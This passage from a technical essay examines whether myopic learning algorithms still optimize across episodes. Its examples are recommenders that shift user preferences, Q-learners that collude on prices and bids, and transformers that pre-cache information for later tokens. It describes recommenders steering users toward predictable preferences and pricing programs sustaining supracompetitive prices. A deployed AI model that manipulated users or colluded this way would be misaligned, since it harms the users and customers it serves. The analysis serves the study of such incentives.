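Large platforms can change what people consume, and therefore the data the platforms collect. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. Better recommendations increased engagement and moved viewing from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones. The experiment measured viewing rather than preferences, so subscribers may simply have found more of what they already liked.

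### Drift that an algorithm causes and drift that it selects

A confined learner can still change people's interests. Suppose a reader clicks on 50% of sports articles and 40% of political ones, and seeing either kind increases the reader's interest in it. A bandit that maximizes the chance of a click now will show sports, and the reader will become more interested in sports. The bandit causes this change, but the effect on later clicks played no part in its choice of articles.

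Now suppose that political articles also make the reader click more on everything the next day. An algorithm that selects actions for their later effects might show politics and lose 0.1 clicks now. Low external regret limits how often a learner can accept such a loss. If sports articles had the later benefit instead, this algorithm and one that selects only for immediate clicks would both show sports, and their choices alone wouldn't tell them apart.

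In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize engagement over a longer period, both with simulated users. The users started with similar preferences, and their choices were more predictable in some regions of preference space than in others. The long-horizon recommender drove users strongly towards one region. The myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but much less. Users drifted the other way when recommendations were random, so the myopic recommender did cause a shift.

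The long-horizon recommender achieved more engagement than the myopic one, 7.49 against 5.71. Carroll and colleagues then scored the items users chose by the preferences those users had started with. The myopic recommender scored 1.99 and the long-horizon one scored −0.08. In this simulation, removing the incentive to change users reduced the change but did not eliminate it.

A third recommender used the longer horizon but was penalized for moving users away from their initial preferences and from those they would have developed under random recommendations. It scored 6.21 on initial preferences, with engagement of 5.28. A designer who mainly wants to preserve preferences might therefore do better with a penalty than with myopia. But Carroll and colleagues trained this recommender on the same measures they used to judge it, and in practice the penalty requires a model of how preferences change.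 They also set up the simulation so that a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive to manipulate, so the size of the difference may not carry over to real users.

As in the forecasting example, changing a drift's later effect can show whether the algorithm selected the drift. If cooperating in the test game no longer raised the next reward, the ε-greedy learner would stop cooperating, so the later benefit must have sustained its cooperation even though each update was confined to one episode. EXP3 would learn to defect with or without the benefit.

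Designers can run this test in a simulation but rarely on real people. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that when an algorithm keeps learning from its users, it is hard to tell whether the algorithm has learned about them, they have changed on their own, or it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders secret, which is a further obstacle for outside researchers.

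## Two or more myopic learners and the condition on learning rates

In the test game, a learner plays against its own past. Many commercial learners also face other learners, such as a rival shop's pricing program. Each program's choices affect what the other learns, and so how it behaves in later episodes. If a shop keeps its price high today, its rival's program may not learn to cut prices later. A learner with a zero-discount objective should ignore this benefit and choose whatever price earns the most now. Yet two Q-learners can end up cooperating most of the time, even if neither can observe or remember what the other did.

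### How two Q-learners fall into step

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains this with an investment game. Two players have $2 each and decide at the same time whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally, even if only one of them paid in. If both invest, each gets 2g. If neither does, each keeps 2. If only one invests, the investor gets g and the other player gets 2 + g. Whatever the other player does, investing costs the investor 2 − g and gives the other player g, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which investing means cooperating.

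Both players use ε-greedy Q-learning, which updates only the estimate for the action just taken. Neither has any memory of past rounds, so neither can learn to retaliate.

In simulations with ε = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the learners settled on defection when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated most of the time, in irregular cycles.

A cycle starts with cooperation as the greedy action for both learners, A and B. Each occasionally defects at random, usually while the other is cooperating. These defections earn a high reward, so each learner's estimate for defecting slowly rises until, in one learner, say A, it overtakes the estimate for cooperating. A then defects on most rounds. B now earns much less by cooperating, so its estimate for cooperating falls and it soon switches to defecting too.

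Once both learners defect, defecting earns much less than before. Both update their estimate of its value on nearly every round, so the estimate falls fast. They rarely cooperate, so their estimate for cooperating hardly changes and still reflects the earlier period when both cooperated. It soon exceeds the estimate for defecting again, and both learners go back to cooperating.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The learners explore independently, but their estimates move together because each one's reward depends on both actions.

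The test game shows how uneven the speeds are. When g = 4/3, multiplying the investment game's payoffs by 3/4 and subtracting 2 gives the test game's payoffs, except that the second learner's current action replaces the agent's previous action. This mapping and the figures below are not from Banchio and Mantegazza. The table uses their values of ε and the learning rate, sets γ to 0, and starts both estimates at −0.053, where the cycle balances.

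| Expected change per round, in thousandths | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation is greedy for both** | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| **Defection is greedy for both** | −2.2 | −18.9 |

Relative to cooperating, defecting gains about 0.0011 per round during joint cooperation and loses about 0.0166 per round during joint defection. One round of joint defection therefore offsets about 15 rounds of joint cooperation, so cooperation is the greedy action about 94% of the time. With exploration, each learner cooperates on about 89% of rounds.

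### The exploration threshold

Banchio and Mantegazza analyse the game in continuous time, as if updates were extremely small and frequent, so that the estimates follow their expected changes. They also assume that both learners start with the same estimates. Their Proposition 1 states that a cooperative resting point then exists only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At this resting point the two estimates are equal, and the learners divide their time between cooperating and defecting. A second resting point, at defection, always exists. Below the threshold, the starting estimates determine which one the learners reach. Above it, they always end up defecting. (Two later passages in the paper state the condition the other way round, but the proof supports this version.)

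The fraction under the square root is what a player loses by cooperating, divided by what the other player gains. The last column below gives the result of the earlier tie calculation for each value of g.

| g | Cost divided by benefit | Threshold for ε | Cooperation at the resting point if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 83% |
| 4/3 (test game) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 89% |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 92% |
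| 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 94% |

At g = 1.8, the learners would have to act at random on two thirds of rounds to rule out lasting cooperation. Few designers would accept that much exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza note that studies of Q-learning in games usually set the exploration rate ε to 0.1 or less.

The test game's threshold, 0.293, is the same as in the single-learner calculation. That calculation assumed that the agent's previous and current actions come from the same policy, and Proposition 1 assumes that both learners have the same estimates and hence the same policy. In both cases, the action that the learner can't see comes from a policy with the same greedy action as its own, so the equations are identical.

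The simulations used γ = 0.9, but the threshold doesn't depend on the discount factor. A learner without memory is in the same state after every round, whatever it did, so the future-value term adds the same amount to the target for either action. That term may influence which starting estimates lead to cooperation, but the cooperative resting point remains when γ is 0. The simulated cooperation therefore isn't evidence of foresight.

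Assuming identical starting estimates is more restrictive. Without that assumption, the system is chaotic, and Banchio and Mantegazza rely on simulations. In these, the time spent cooperating stays close to the value their formula gives.

*Spontaneous coupling of Q-learning algorithms in equilibrium* (Conjeaud, 2023) lets the learners' exploration rates differ. Coupling disappears if one learner always acts at random, because the other faces an opponent whose behaviour never changes. It also disappears if one never explores and the other does. Coupling remains possible if neither explores, and it also occurred in simulations at moderate exploration rates.

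Conjeaud proves that every equilibrium involves some cooperation even when designers compete, each picking an exploration rate to maximize their own learner's long-run reward. More exploration lets a learner exploit the other during cooperative phases, but it may also end those phases altogether.

### Equal learning rates

Exploration matters here because it determines how often the learner updates each estimate. Banchio and Mantegazza define the relative learning rate of an action as

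relative rate of a = (rate at which the estimate for a updates) / (sum of these rates over all actions)

For ε-greedy Q-learning with two actions and ε = 0.1, the relative rates are 0.95 for the greedy action and 0.05 for the other.

Their Theorem 3 covers games with a dominant action, one that is best regardless of what the other players do. If a learner's relative rates are equal for all actions, its estimate for the dominant action eventually becomes the highest and stays there. This holds for any number of other players, using any learning algorithm. If the dominant action is only weakly better in some cases, the other players must also keep trying all their actions.

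In the investment game, if the estimates for cooperating and defecting update at the same rate, they average rewards over the same rounds with the same weights, so both reflect the same behaviour by the other player. Defecting is better by 2 − g in every round, so the gap between the estimates moves steadily towards 2 − g. When the reward for defecting falls, the estimate for cooperating falls as quickly as the estimate for defecting.

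One learner with equal learning rates is enough to break the coupling in a two-player game. It learns to defect regardless of its opponent, so an ordinary Q-learner playing against it eventually faces nearly constant defection and learns to defect too.

Equal rates are sufficient but not necessary. At ε = 0.35 in the test game, the relative rates are 0.825 and 0.175, and defection still wins because ε is above the threshold. The companion result, Theorem 2, shows only that in any prisoner's dilemma, some unequal rates produce a cooperative tie.

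Corollary 2 gives a practical way to equalize the rates. After each round, the algorithm calculates what each action would have earned given the other players' actions, and updates all the estimates. In the investment game this takes only simple arithmetic, since a player who invested would have received 2 − g more by not investing. Ordinary supervised learning works in a similar way.

The calculation has to hold the other players' actions fixed. If a pricing program instead simulated how rivals would respond to a price cut over the following month, its estimates would include the later effects the designer wanted to exclude.

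### Importance weighting and policy gradient

Importance weighting also equalizes the rates. When the algorithm takes an action that has probability p, it divides the learning rate by p, so the action's average update rate no longer depends on p. Theorem 3 then predicts that two such learners will defect.

The prediction depends on small updates. With a learning rate of 0.05 and an action the learner takes 5% of the time, the weighted learning rate is 1, so a single reward replaces the estimate. A larger learning rate would overshoot. A designer who uses this remedy with ε-greedy exploration therefore needs a learning rate well below the probability of the rarest action.

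EXP3 uses importance weighting, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the theorem requires estimates that level off, and EXP3's running totals grow without limit. EXP3's regret bound leads to the same prediction as the theorem, because the bound also holds against another learner.

Policy gradient is also outside the theorem, and it defects even though its rates look unequal. Consider REINFORCE with one parameter per action and γ = 0. The expected change in each parameter is the action's probability times the difference between its expected reward and the policy's average reward. A rare action's parameter therefore gets the same small factor as a rare action's estimate in Q-learning. But if the learner cooperates with probability p, the lead of the parameter for defecting grows on average by

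2p(1 − p)(2 − g)

per round, leaving out the learning rate. This is positive regardless of the other player's behaviour. The average reward in the update reflects what the other player is doing now, whereas a Q-learner compares an up-to-date estimate with an old one. As in the single-learner game, policy gradient can lose this protection if it trains on stored rounds.

All these results assume that the learners randomize independently. Two copies of REINFORCE that used the same random numbers would always take the same action, so each would receive only the payoffs for joint cooperation and joint defection. Cooperation would then look better than defection, even though the update formula is the same.

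### Prices set by myopic learners

The theorems apply fairly directly to pricing. Banchio and Mantegazza give an example with two firms that have no costs and can each charge 0.5 or 2. Customers buy 3 units minus the lower price, from the cheaper firm, and the firms split the sales if they charge the same. These are the profits for one firm:

| | Rival charges 0.5 | Rival charges 2 |
|---|---|---|
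| **Firm charges 0.5** | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| **Firm charges 2** | 0 | 1 |

The low price is dominant, but both firms earn more if both charge the high one. Two greedy Q-learners with γ = 0 can settle at either price, depending on their starting estimates, if each updates only its estimate for the price it just charged. If each updates its estimates for both prices every round, they always end up at the low price.

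The greedy learners in this example can get stuck simply because they don't explore, even without coupling. If the high price earns 1 and the estimate for the low price starts below 1, neither firm ever tries the low price. Banchio and Mantegazza report that the high price persists even when the firms explore. This is consistent with the tie calculation, in which the high price would be the greedy choice about 95% of the time at ε = 0.1.

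This example simplifies an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022). According to Banchio and Mantegazza, the experiment simulated two firms as Q-learners with γ = 0. Each had a cost of 2 per unit and chose from 100 evenly spaced prices between 0.01 and 10. The cheaper firm won the whole market, and equal prices split it. In a single round, rational firms would both charge either 2.0282 or 2.1291, the two lowest prices above cost. When the Q-learners updated only their estimate for the price they had charged, prices ended up above the competitive level. When they updated their estimates for all prices, using what each price would have earned, prices became competitive.

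The two versions had the same objective and the same discount factor, so the updating rule must account for the difference. No single price is dominant in this market, so Theorem 3 doesn't apply. Theorem 4 does, but only if all the firms use equal learning rates and a small ε. Under those conditions, the learners will settle on actions that survive the repeated removal of dominated ones, which here means one of those two lowest prices.

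A real firm can't easily calculate its profit at every price, because it would need to know the rival's price and how demand responds. Partial knowledge may still help. Conjeaud reports that Asker and colleagues found prices fell considerably closer to the competitive level when the algorithm was given only the information that demand falls as prices rise.

Auctions show a similar pattern. Conjeaud also describes simulations by Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) in which Q-learners bid in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. The learners settled on collusive bids unless they could see the previous round's highest bid and use it to work out what other bids would have earned. Google already tells bidders in its display-advertising auctions the minimum bid that would have won, which is enough for that calculation.

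Banchio and Mantegazza also simulated two advertisers, again learners with no memory, bidding on three keywords, their two brand names and a neutral term. Bidding on all three was the dominant strategy, and more than half of the 50 runs ended with both advertisers doing so. In 18 runs, each advertiser learned to stay out of the auction for the other's brand name. This doubled both advertisers' expected payoff, from 0.3 to 0.6 per round, at the expense of the site selling the advertisements.

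Other bandit algorithms can also produce high prices. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found this for the upper confidence bound algorithm in *Algorithmic Collusion*. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute those prices to coordinated experiments. In their own model, by contrast, the learners experiment independently and only their estimates become correlated.

Two copies of UCB with the same starting data and tie-breaking rule always choose the same action, because UCB is deterministic. In the test game, each copy earns 0 when both cooperate and −1/2 when both defect. The exploration bonus occasionally makes them defect, but always together, so neither gets data on defecting alone, which would earn 1/2. They end up cooperating on nearly every round. Importance weighting would change nothing here, because each chosen action has a probability of 1. Calculating what the other action would have earned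 would reveal the reward for defecting alone. This is an extreme case, since rivals with different data would be less synchronized.

### Gradient ascent in a market where both sides want higher prices

A more recent result seems to contradict the analysis of policy gradient. Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Handshake* that two traders using gradient ascent to maximize their immediate gain in wealth reach what the paper calls collusion.

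One trader, the market maker, sets how strongly each purchase raises the price and each sale lowers it. The other, the market taker, chooses how much to buy or sell. Both always own some of the asset. Foscari and colleagues define collusion as a price that grows without limit relative to what it would have been if trades had no effect on it.

The trade itself makes neither side richer on average, because it takes place at the price that it produces (assuming that outside shocks leave the price unchanged on average). What remains is the effect on the assets each trader owns:

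expected gain = expected price change × own holdings

If the price rises by $0.01, a maker with 60 shares gains $0.60 and a taker with 40 shares gains $0.40. Foscari and colleagues show that each trader's immediate payoff is a positive multiple of the same quantity, so both gain in the current round from anything that raises the expected price.

The collusive result comes from the game, not from later reward influencing the update. In the test game, it corresponds to setting β above 0, where cooperating increases immediate reward, so a myopic learner should cooperate. The paper's general convergence theorem also assumes that every update either increases the effect of purchases on the price or decreases the effect of sales, so it would hold for any algorithm whose updates do this.

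The result still matters to regulators, since customers may pay too much even when every algorithm is perfectly myopic. But it isn't evidence that gradient ascent optimizes for reward beyond the episode. Testing that would require a game like the prisoner's dilemma, where the action that benefits both players in the long run lowers each player's immediate reward.

### Cooperation that does depend on the future

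Learners with memory and a discount factor above 0 can cooperate for another reason. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) studies two Q-learners that observe both players' previous actions and share one table of estimates. If the starting estimates for cooperating are high enough, the learning rate is small and there is little exploration, the learners move from constant defection to a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players chose the same action in the last round and defects otherwise.

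Against Pavlov, a player who defects gains once and then faces a round of joint defection before cooperation resumes. Pavlov can therefore be stable only if the loss in the next round, after discounting, is larger than the immediate gain:

γ > (reward for defecting alone − reward for joint cooperation) / (reward for joint cooperation − reward for joint defection)

In the investment game with g = 1.8, Pavlov is stable only if γ is above 0.125. With the test game's payoffs, γ would have to be above 1, so Pavlov is never stable there. The bound is positive in every prisoner's dilemma, which rules out this kind of cooperation at γ = 0.

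Experiments with such learners are therefore weak evidence about myopic ones. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learners with human players in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The discount factors ranged from 0.5 to 0.95, so the next round always had at least half the weight of the current one. With the standard settings, the algorithms cooperated less than humans in all twelve versions, and they never cooperated when both the discount factor and the reward for cooperating were low.

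Prices alone may not distinguish the two kinds of cooperation. Under spontaneous coupling, a defection also leads to a period of joint defection, which looks like punishment even though neither learner has a punishment strategy. Setting γ to 0 removes any incentive to avoid future punishment, but it does not remove the coupling.

Giving myopic learners a memory doesn't necessarily remove the coupling either. At γ = 0, a learner that sees last round's actions keeps separate estimates for each of the four combinations of actions, and within each combination the two learners face the original game again. In the single-learner test game, seeing the previous action was enough to make Q-learning defect, because that action determined the rest of the reward. With two learners, the reward depends on the other learner's current action, which can't be fully inferred from last round's actions.

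## Shared parameters and function approximation

Most of the learners described above keep a separate estimate or parameter for each case. A news recommender can't do that, because there are far more combinations of reader and article than it could store. It uses function approximation instead, in which the same parameters produce the output for many cases, so an update after one episode also changes what the model does in other episodes.

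### When learning from one episode changes another

Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss in one episode and g₂ the gradient in another. A gradient step on the first episode subtracts ηg₁ from the parameters, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss in the other episode changes by about

−η × (g₁ · g₂)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Learning from one episode lowers the loss in the other if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. In a table, two different cases share no parameters, so the inner product of their gradients is zero.

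The update is −ηg₁ whatever the value of g₂, so a lower loss in a later episode does not show that the algorithm is optimizing across episodes. Over many episodes, the updates add up and the shared parameters settle on a compromise that may fit common cases better and rare ones worse. This compromise depends on the episodes as they occurred and does not account for how an action in one episode changes the next.

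In an invented variant of the test game, the agent alternates between ordinary rounds and bonus rounds. In a bonus round, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting and has no effect on later rounds. The agent can't tell the two kinds apart, so a single parameter sets its probability of cooperating, p, in both. Under REINFORCE at γ = 0, the expected change in that parameter, leaving out the learning rate, is +p(1 − p) in a bonus round and −(1/2)p(1 − p) in an ordinary round. The sum is positive, so the agent ends up cooperating in both kinds of round. Its reward in the ordinary rounds is then 0, compared with −1/2 if it always defected.

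Here the side effect of the bonus rounds raises later reward. To test whether this later reward affects what the agent learns, suppose that cooperating in an ordinary round lowers the next ordinary reward by 1 instead of raising it. Constant cooperation then earns −2 per ordinary round, but both expected updates stay the same, so the agent still learns to cooperate. An algorithm that optimized across episodes would learn to defect instead.

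The agent in this example would fail the test because it cooperates in the ordinary rounds, even though no later reward influenced its training. Krueger and colleagues point out that hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. If the agent could recognize bonus rounds and had a separate parameter for them, it would cooperate in those and defect in the ordinary rounds.

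A harder case arises when actions determine which episodes come next. Suppose every cooperation leads to a round in which cooperating earns 1 more than defecting, and every defection leads to a round in which it earns 1/2 less. With one shared parameter, the average update is

p(1 − p) × [p − (1 − p)/2]

This is positive when p is above 1/3, so an agent that starts above 1/3 moves to constant cooperation and one that starts below it moves to constant defection. Subtracting 10 from both possible rewards in every round that follows a cooperation would make cooperating disastrous in the long run, but it wouldn't change the average update. Cooperation persists because it leads to rounds that train the agent to cooperate, not because the agent seeks later reward.

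The same kind of loop could arise in recommenders. Krueger and colleagues mention news outlets whose inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. If all readers share the model's parameters, the readers who stay supply most of the updates, which push the model towards more inflammatory articles. Each update is confined to one episode, but what the model eventually learns still depends on how its recommendations changed the audience.

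### A model that sees the state but underuses it

Showing a tabular Q-learner its previous action corrects the averaging error that made some agents cooperate, but this may not be enough with function approximation. The calculation below is not from Krueger and colleagues.

Suppose a linear model predicts the reward as

b + w × [cooperated last step] + v × [cooperates now]

The game's reward formula has exactly this form, with b = −1/2, a state weight w of 1 and an action weight v of −1/2. Least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest average squared error, recovers all three from the 2,000 logged steps used earlier. The log includes both a cooperative period and a defecting one, but this doesn't distort the estimates because the state weight accounts for the difference between good and bad states.

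Now hold the state weight at a fraction λ of its true value (this λ has nothing to do with eligibility traces). Part of the state's effect, (1 − λ) × [cooperated last step], is left unexplained, and least squares assigns as much of it as it can to the action. The action weight becomes

−1/2 + (1 − λ) × Cov(action, state)/Var(action)

Here Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the action and the state vary together, and Var is the variance of the action. With two actions, the ratio equals the share of cooperations that followed a cooperation minus the share of defections that followed a cooperation. In the log, that is 0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81.

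| State weight as a fraction of its true value (λ) | Action weight | Apparently better action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | Defect |
| 0.75 | −0.30 | Defect |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | Defect |
| 0.25 | +0.11 | Cooperate |
| 0 | +0.31 | Cooperate |

The last row shows the original error, with the same gap of 0.31 as for a learner with no information about the state. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and here the model omits only part of the variable.

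Ordinary training choices such as regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, can have this effect. If the loss is the mean squared error plus κ(w² + v²), where κ is a constant, the action weight shrinks to about −0.37 at κ = 0.01 and turns positive at about κ = 0.14. This happens because the state and the action usually match in this log, so two small positive weights fit it fairly well at a low penalty.

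Stopping training early has a similar effect. If both weights start at zero and the inputs are centred on their averages, gradient descent first raises the action weight to about +0.09. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weight takes about 415 steps over the whole log to turn negative. Gradient descent learns what the two inputs have in common about ten times faster than it learns how they differ.

Limited capacity is probably the more serious problem in a real recommender. The model gets the article it is about to show as an explicit input, but the effects of its earlier recommendations on a reader may be spread over hundreds of weak signals. A small network is likely to capture the effect of the current article much better than the effects of earlier ones.

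In the test game, the action weight can't turn positive while λ is above 1/2, because the two shares differ by at most 1. In the 10-for-1 dilemma from *Scheming AIs*, λ would have to be above 0.9 to guarantee this.

An ε-greedy learner that kept refitting this model to its whole history could also get stuck near a tie. Under the same approximation, with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.25, there is a stable tie at about 83% cooperation. When λ is above about 0.38, there is no tie and the learner favors defection. Importance weighting removes the covariance, so the action weight is −1/2 for any λ.

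Policy gradient inherits the model's error if it multiplies its scores by the model's predicted reward for each action instead of the reward the agent received.

### Value learning with and without the stop-gradient

Once γ is above 0, a learner that estimates values has to decide whether an update should also change its estimate for the next state. Let V(s) be the estimated value of state s. After a reward r and a move to state s′, the error is

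δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The usual update puts a stop-gradient on the target, r + γV(s′). It changes the parameters by αδ∇V(s), where α is the learning rate and ∇V(s) is the gradient of the estimate for s. This is a semi-gradient, because it follows only part of the derivative of the squared error. Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, analysed the residual gradient, which differentiates the target as well:

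αδ × [∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′)]

Suppose a table holds an estimate of 0 for both states, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The semi-gradient update raises V(s) to 0.1 and leaves V(s′) unchanged. The residual gradient also raises V(s) to 0.1, but it lowers V(s′) to −0.09 because that makes the error smaller, even though nothing bad has happened in s′.

At γ = 0 the target is r, which doesn't depend on the parameters, so the target's gradient is zero. The semi-gradient and full-gradient updates are then both αδ∇V(s), and a myopic learner learns the same thing with either one.

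When γ > 0 and states share parameters, they can lead to opposite results. In a standard example, two states share a single parameter θ, with V(s) = θ and V(s′) = 2θ. The reward is always 0, so the correct θ is 0. The learner trains only on moves from s to s′. With α = 0.1, each update multiplies θ by the following factor.

| γ | Semi-gradient | Residual gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
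| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.94 |

At γ = 0.9, the semi-gradient update makes θ grow without limit, because raising V(s) towards its target raises the target by more. According to *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), most semi-gradient methods can diverge when they use nonlinear function approximation or data from another policy, while the residual gradient converges to a local minimum under mild conditions. Semi-gradient methods have still had great practical success, including human-level play on Atari games.

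The difference matters to a designer who wants to keep the objective within one episode if a coding mistake leaves γ nonzero at an episode boundary. Both updates then let later episodes' rewards affect this episode's estimates, as a bootstrapped critic does, but the residual gradient also changes the next episode's estimates to fit this episode's rewards.

### Gradients that pass through memory

A recurrent network can also connect episodes, because it passes a set of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. During training, backpropagation carries the gradient of each loss back through those numbers to the parameters that produced them at earlier steps. If a programmer carries the memory across an episode boundary without blocking the gradient, the loss in one episode trains what the network stored in the episode before. A stop-gradient at the boundary prevents this while still letting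 the network read the old memory.

In the test game, an open gradient path between steps wouldn't by itself give a cooperative move credit for the next reward. The action is a random draw, which the derivative can't pass through, so REINFORCE would only train the network to remember whatever helps it choose at the next step. But storing that information can take up capacity that the present step needs, which lowers performance now to improve it later.

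Programmers often block such paths just to save computation. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) studies a network that runs the same layers several times in a loop and treats the state entering the last few loops as a constant. By its count, each loop takes 2 units of compute to run and 4 more to differentiate, so four loops take 16 units instead of 24 when gradients pass through only the last two. The gradient still reaches the layers that produce the initial encoding of the text, because every loop also reads that encoding directly. A designer who puts a stop-gradient at an episode boundary needs to check for similar paths around it.

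Confinement that exists only to save memory or compute may also disappear once gradients need less of either. Self Forcing, a training method for video generators, treats the stored context from earlier frames as fixed because passing gradients through the whole stored history runs out of memory. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) avoids this by generating the video without gradients and then using a second pass to reconstruct the link from later frames to the earlier context. Gradients from later losses can then reach earlier steps, and five training steps take 11.7 seconds instead of 10.4.

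Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention as their memory. At each position in a text, the network computes intermediate numbers called activations, and attention lets every later position read them. If each document is one episode, gradients through attention stay within the episode as long as no document can attend to another. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, pack several documents into each training sequence and block attention between them. Otherwise, the loss on one document would train the activations of an unrelated document before it.

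If each token counts as an episode, ordinary training doesn't confine the objective to one episode, because gradients from the loss on later tokens flow back to the activations at earlier ones.

### Blocking gradients from later tokens

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measured how much this matters. Earlier work had shown that activations at one position contain information about tokens further ahead, and the paper considered two explanations. One is "pre-caching", in which the model computes things that are useless for the next token because they will help later. The other is "breadcrumbs", in which whatever helps with the next token also happens to help later.

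The gradient of the total loss is a sum over pairs of positions. Each term describes how the parameters, as used at position i, affect the loss at position j. The terms in which j comes after i encourage pre-caching. Wu and colleagues removed these terms by giving each position a copy of the earlier activations with a stop-gradient, which they called myopic training. The model can still read all the earlier activations, and each loss still trains the weights that read them.

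They define a model as myopic if no other parameters would predict the next token better, given the activations that the model's own parameters stored earlier. This definition closely resembles performative stability. They prove that myopic training converges to such a model, but only under assumptions, such as strong convexity, that real networks don't satisfy.

The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. The inputs are random numbers. The target at each position is usually the current input, but with probability p it is a sum of sines calculated from the previous ten inputs. A small Transformer can do this well only if it calculates each sine when the input arrives and stores the result. With ordinary training it learned to do so, even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the stored sines are never needed. The myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26 (scaled by p), compared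 with less than 0.1 for ordinary training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

The difference was much smaller on real text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on passages of 64 tokens.

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Predicts from activations stored by the ordinary model | 3.26 |
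| Can't read earlier positions | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 means that ordinary training gives the correct token about 13% more probability on geometric average. The myopic model still gets 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The third version can devote all its capacity to the next token because another model supplies its memory, yet it gains only 0.02. Preparing for later tokens therefore seems to make GPT-2 only slightly worse at predicting the next one.

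Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the gap grew with model size. They started from checkpoints that had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from the models having to adapt to the new rule.

Padding the numbers in a multiplication task with extra zeros gives a network more positions at which to compute, but myopic training can remove the benefit. With the longer padding, the ordinary model improved to 99% accuracy on five-digit multiplications, while the myopic model fell from 39% to 5%.

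Wu and colleagues also split the gradient of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model into the part from the immediate token and the part from later tokens. The immediate part was larger throughout training. Pre-caching is different from influencing the world, because during training on a fixed text, no prediction changes the tokens that follow. A position can affect later ones only through the stored memory.

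### What later work adds

Blocking gradients through attention leaves another connection between positions in place, because a Transformer uses the same parameters everywhere. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, measured both connections in a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Such models learn to represent the whole board, including squares that make no difference to the next move. Rofin and colleagues estimated how much each part of the gradient contributed to representing a square. These are their 95% confidence intervals:

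| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the same position | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later losses, through attention | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Everything else, through shared parameters | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

When the model tracked squares that didn't matter yet, shared parameters contributed more than preparation through attention. A square that is irrelevant now matters at other points in the game, and the parameters trained to track it then also track it now. The same kind of side effect occurs in the bonus rounds. A myopically trained Transformer can therefore compute things that only help later, and finding them in its activations isn't evidence that later losses trained it to prepare.

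Monea and colleagues tested whether predicting now and preparing for later compete for capacity. They added an extra position after every token to make the prediction, so that the token's own position could specialize in memory. Loss fell at every model size, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and 0.068 at 1.7 billion. Much of that came from the extra computation, since the gain was about 0.02 at every size over a control that had the same computation but didn't separate the two roles. Wu and colleagues also found 0.02 for GPT-2, although the two experiments differ too much for the match to mean much. The design is the opposite of myopic training because it devotes part of the network to helping later predictions.

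How far ahead the stored information reaches seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the amount of information about future tokens fell steadily with distance in a grammar task but stayed fairly high in a long path-finding task.

Experiments on larger models have mostly used rhyme, and their results conflict. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the previous line in three model families, more easily in larger models. They also swapped activations between runs to test whether the models used this information, and only Gemma-3-27B did. *What's the plan?*, a separate paper, describes planning of this kind as universal, because adding a vector to the activations at the end of a line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. An added vector can push a network into a state it wouldn't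 normally reach, so the swapping experiments are better evidence of what the models ordinarily do. Neither method shows whether later losses or shared parameters put the information there. Finding out would require a comparison with myopically trained models of the same size, which nobody seems to have published for models this large.

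## Population-based training and other outer loops

The learners described so far change only through their own updates. In practice, an engineer or a program usually compares several learners, or several versions of one learner, and decides which to keep. This comparison is an outer loop, and each learner's ordinary updates form the inner loop. Krueger and colleagues found that REINFORCE and stochastic gradient descent, which passed their tests when run alone, often failed them inside an outer loop, even though the rewards, the loss function and the zero discount factor had not changed.

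### How population-based training works

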